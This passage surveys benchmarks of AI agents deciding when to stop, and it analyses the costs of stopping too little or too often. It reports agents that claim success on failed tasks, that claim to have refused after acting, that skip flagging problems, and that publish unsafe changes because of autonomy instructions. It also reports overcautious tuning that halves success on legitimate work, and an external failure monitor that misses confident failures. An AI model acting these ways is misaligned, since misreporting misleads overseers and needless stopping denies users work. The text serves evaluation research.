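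In 19.7 percent of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent went ahead without mentioning a problem. In 17.8 percent it did no harm but didn't explain that it had stopped, so a user might assume the work was done. In 2.6 percent it acted and then claimed to have refused. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

In 74 percent of the failures on problems that appeared midway through a task, the reason to stop had already appeared in a tool's output. The agents were about as cautious in tasks with lasting effects, where they refused or asked 63 percent of the time, as in tasks that only required a report, where they did so 62 percent of the time.

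### Blocked tasks and the reason for stopping

An agent can stop on the right task for the wrong reason, so *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) scores the reason separately. In one task, an agent is asked to recover eleven database records, but only five ever existed. To pass, it must identify the problem, avoid inventing the other six, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. In a first test on 64 blocked tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the problem in 84.4 percent but met all the requirements in only 40.6 percent.

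They also check that the agent itself wrote the message abandoning the task. In one experiment, the surrounding software wrote this message whenever it detected a blocked task. A simple scorer would have counted 53 of the 64 tasks as correct stops by the agent, although the agent wrote none of the messages. This matters for rules like the one Zhang and colleagues enforced. A company may not care whether the agent or the software puts a forged invoice on hold, but a developer who wants to know what the agent learned has to test it with the enforcement switched off.

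*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong et al., 2026) pairs each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that needs the same skills. In one pair, the agent has to merge a code change that fails a required test in the risky version and passes it in the twin. Some risky tasks can be finished safely, so the right response isn't always to stop. After each run, programs check files, databases and network records for harm.

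Each agent attempts both versions four times. A risky task counts only if the agent completed its harmless twin all four times, so an agent can't score well by being incompetent. The agent fails if it causes harm in any of its four attempts at the risky task. Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code failed 20.9 percent of the tasks that counted, so it caused harm in somewhere between 5 and 21 percent of its individual attempts at those tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex failed 63.6 percent, although it could do slightly more of the harmless twins.

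The software that runs a model can make it less likely to stop. In one task, the user told the agent to let anyone download customers' support files without logging in. Kimi K3, running in Codex, recognised the danger and considered pausing, but decided that "stopping to ask for confirmation isn't really an option" because its instructions in Codex were to work autonomously. It published the change. In another attempt, it concluded that the instruction to work autonomously didn't override its judgment about safety, and stopped. GLM-5.3 failed 77.0 percent of tasks in Codex but 28.4 percent in a simpler program without such instructions. Developers should therefore test the invoice agent in the software that will run it.

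When no safe way to finish exists, the benchmark gives credit for any harmless ending, whatever the agent's reason, so an agent that gave up because it was confused would pass. The twins make this less likely but can't rule it out. It would help to score the reason too, as Chen and colleagues do.

### How failures end

A strong agent may almost never report that it has failed. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, examined an agent that fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by the model provider's content filter. The agent had an action for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked the task as done.

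The same system was much better at refusing impossible tasks before starting work. A first stage, the feasibility gate, could read files and inspect windows but not change anything. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones. With only 27 cases, the true refusal rate for impossible tasks could be anywhere from about 55 to 87 percent. Still, the result suggests that an agent judges feasibility better as a separate question than while doing the task.

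The researchers also built an alarm that watches the agent from outside. After each step t, it updates a running total

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

where Sₜ is higher when the agent produces unusually long output, writes phrases such as "not working" or meets unexpected screens. The alarm sounds when W passes a threshold. At one setting, it caught 42.3 percent of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and sounded in 6.6 percent of successful runs.

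Stopping the agent whenever the alarm sounded would have cut the share of solved tasks from 80.3 to 72.3 percent, at a slightly more sensitive setting. Handing control to a stronger model for a short correction worked better, rescuing 23 of the 70 failed tasks that were tried again. But the alarm responds to signs of struggle, and Kumar and colleagues found that it missed failures that ended quickly and confidently. An agent that pays a forged invoice without making the clerk's comparison would probably fail the same way.

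### The price of stopping too often

Tuning an agent to stop can make it worse at ordinary work. Chen and colleagues used an automated search to improve the prompts and software around GPT-5.5. When the search rewarded only correct stopping, success on held-out feasible retail tasks fell from 59.4 to 28.1 percent, while correct stopping on new blocked tasks stayed at 25 percent. A separate search that also rewarded finishing feasible tasks kept success on the held-out feasible tasks at 59.4 percent.

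A benchmark therefore needs to score both errors, but one with equal numbers of blocked and feasible tasks can still rank the wrong agent higher. Suppose the company with 50,000 invoices a year, 50 of them forged, loses £5,000 on each forgery it pays. A bold agent holds 60 percent of forged invoices and 1 percent of genuine ones, while a cautious agent holds 90 percent and 10 percent.

| | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
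|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, if errors are independent | 59% | 81% |
| Forged invoices paid in a year | 20 | 5 |
| Genuine invoices held in a year | 500 | 4,995 |
| Total cost if a needless hold costs £10 | £105,000 | £75,000 |
| Total cost if a needless hold costs £50 | £125,000 | £275,000 |

The cautious agent wins easily on pairs, but it saves the company money only if a needless hold costs less than about £17.

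An agent should stop when the probability that a payment is wrong exceeds the same threshold as before, 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost of a wrong payment divided by the cost of a needless stop. If a wrong payment costs £5,000, the threshold is 0.2 percent when stopping means a £10 phone call and 3.8 percent when it means rejecting a genuine invoice at a cost of £200. The agent should therefore ask a question at a much lower risk of error than it would need to reject the invoice. Liu and colleagues count a question and a refusal as equally correct, so their scores don't measure whether an agent chooses well between the two.

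### Learned stopping or general caution?

None of these benchmarks measures whether an agent learned from demonstrations when to stop. They mostly test general-purpose models on problems a model can detect with common sense, such as a missing tool or contradictory instructions. A high score could come from caution the model learned in other training.

In OpenCUA, a model ended 41.5 percent of the tasks correctly before training on demonstrations and 55.7 percent after. The comparison is rough because the training included other data too. The test also measured whether the model finished on time, not whether it would abort or ask.

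A better test would use a stopping point that general caution can't predict. Suppose one clerk phones every new supplier whose invoice exceeds £500, and another phones only above £3,000. Developers could train one copy of a model on each clerk's recordings, then give both copies invoices for £1,500 from new suppliers. If the copies learned from the recordings, the first should phone the supplier and the second should pay without phoning. If they rely on general caution, both should do the same thing. Developers could also run the original model on these invoices to see how it behaved before training on the recordings.

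The test should also include £1,500 invoices from known suppliers, which both copies should pay. Otherwise the first copy could pass by phoning about every invoice. The amount should appear early in some sessions and late in others, so that the first copy can't pass by phoning at a fixed step. The recordings also need to include the phone calls, because invoices under £500 wouldn't distinguish the two clerks.
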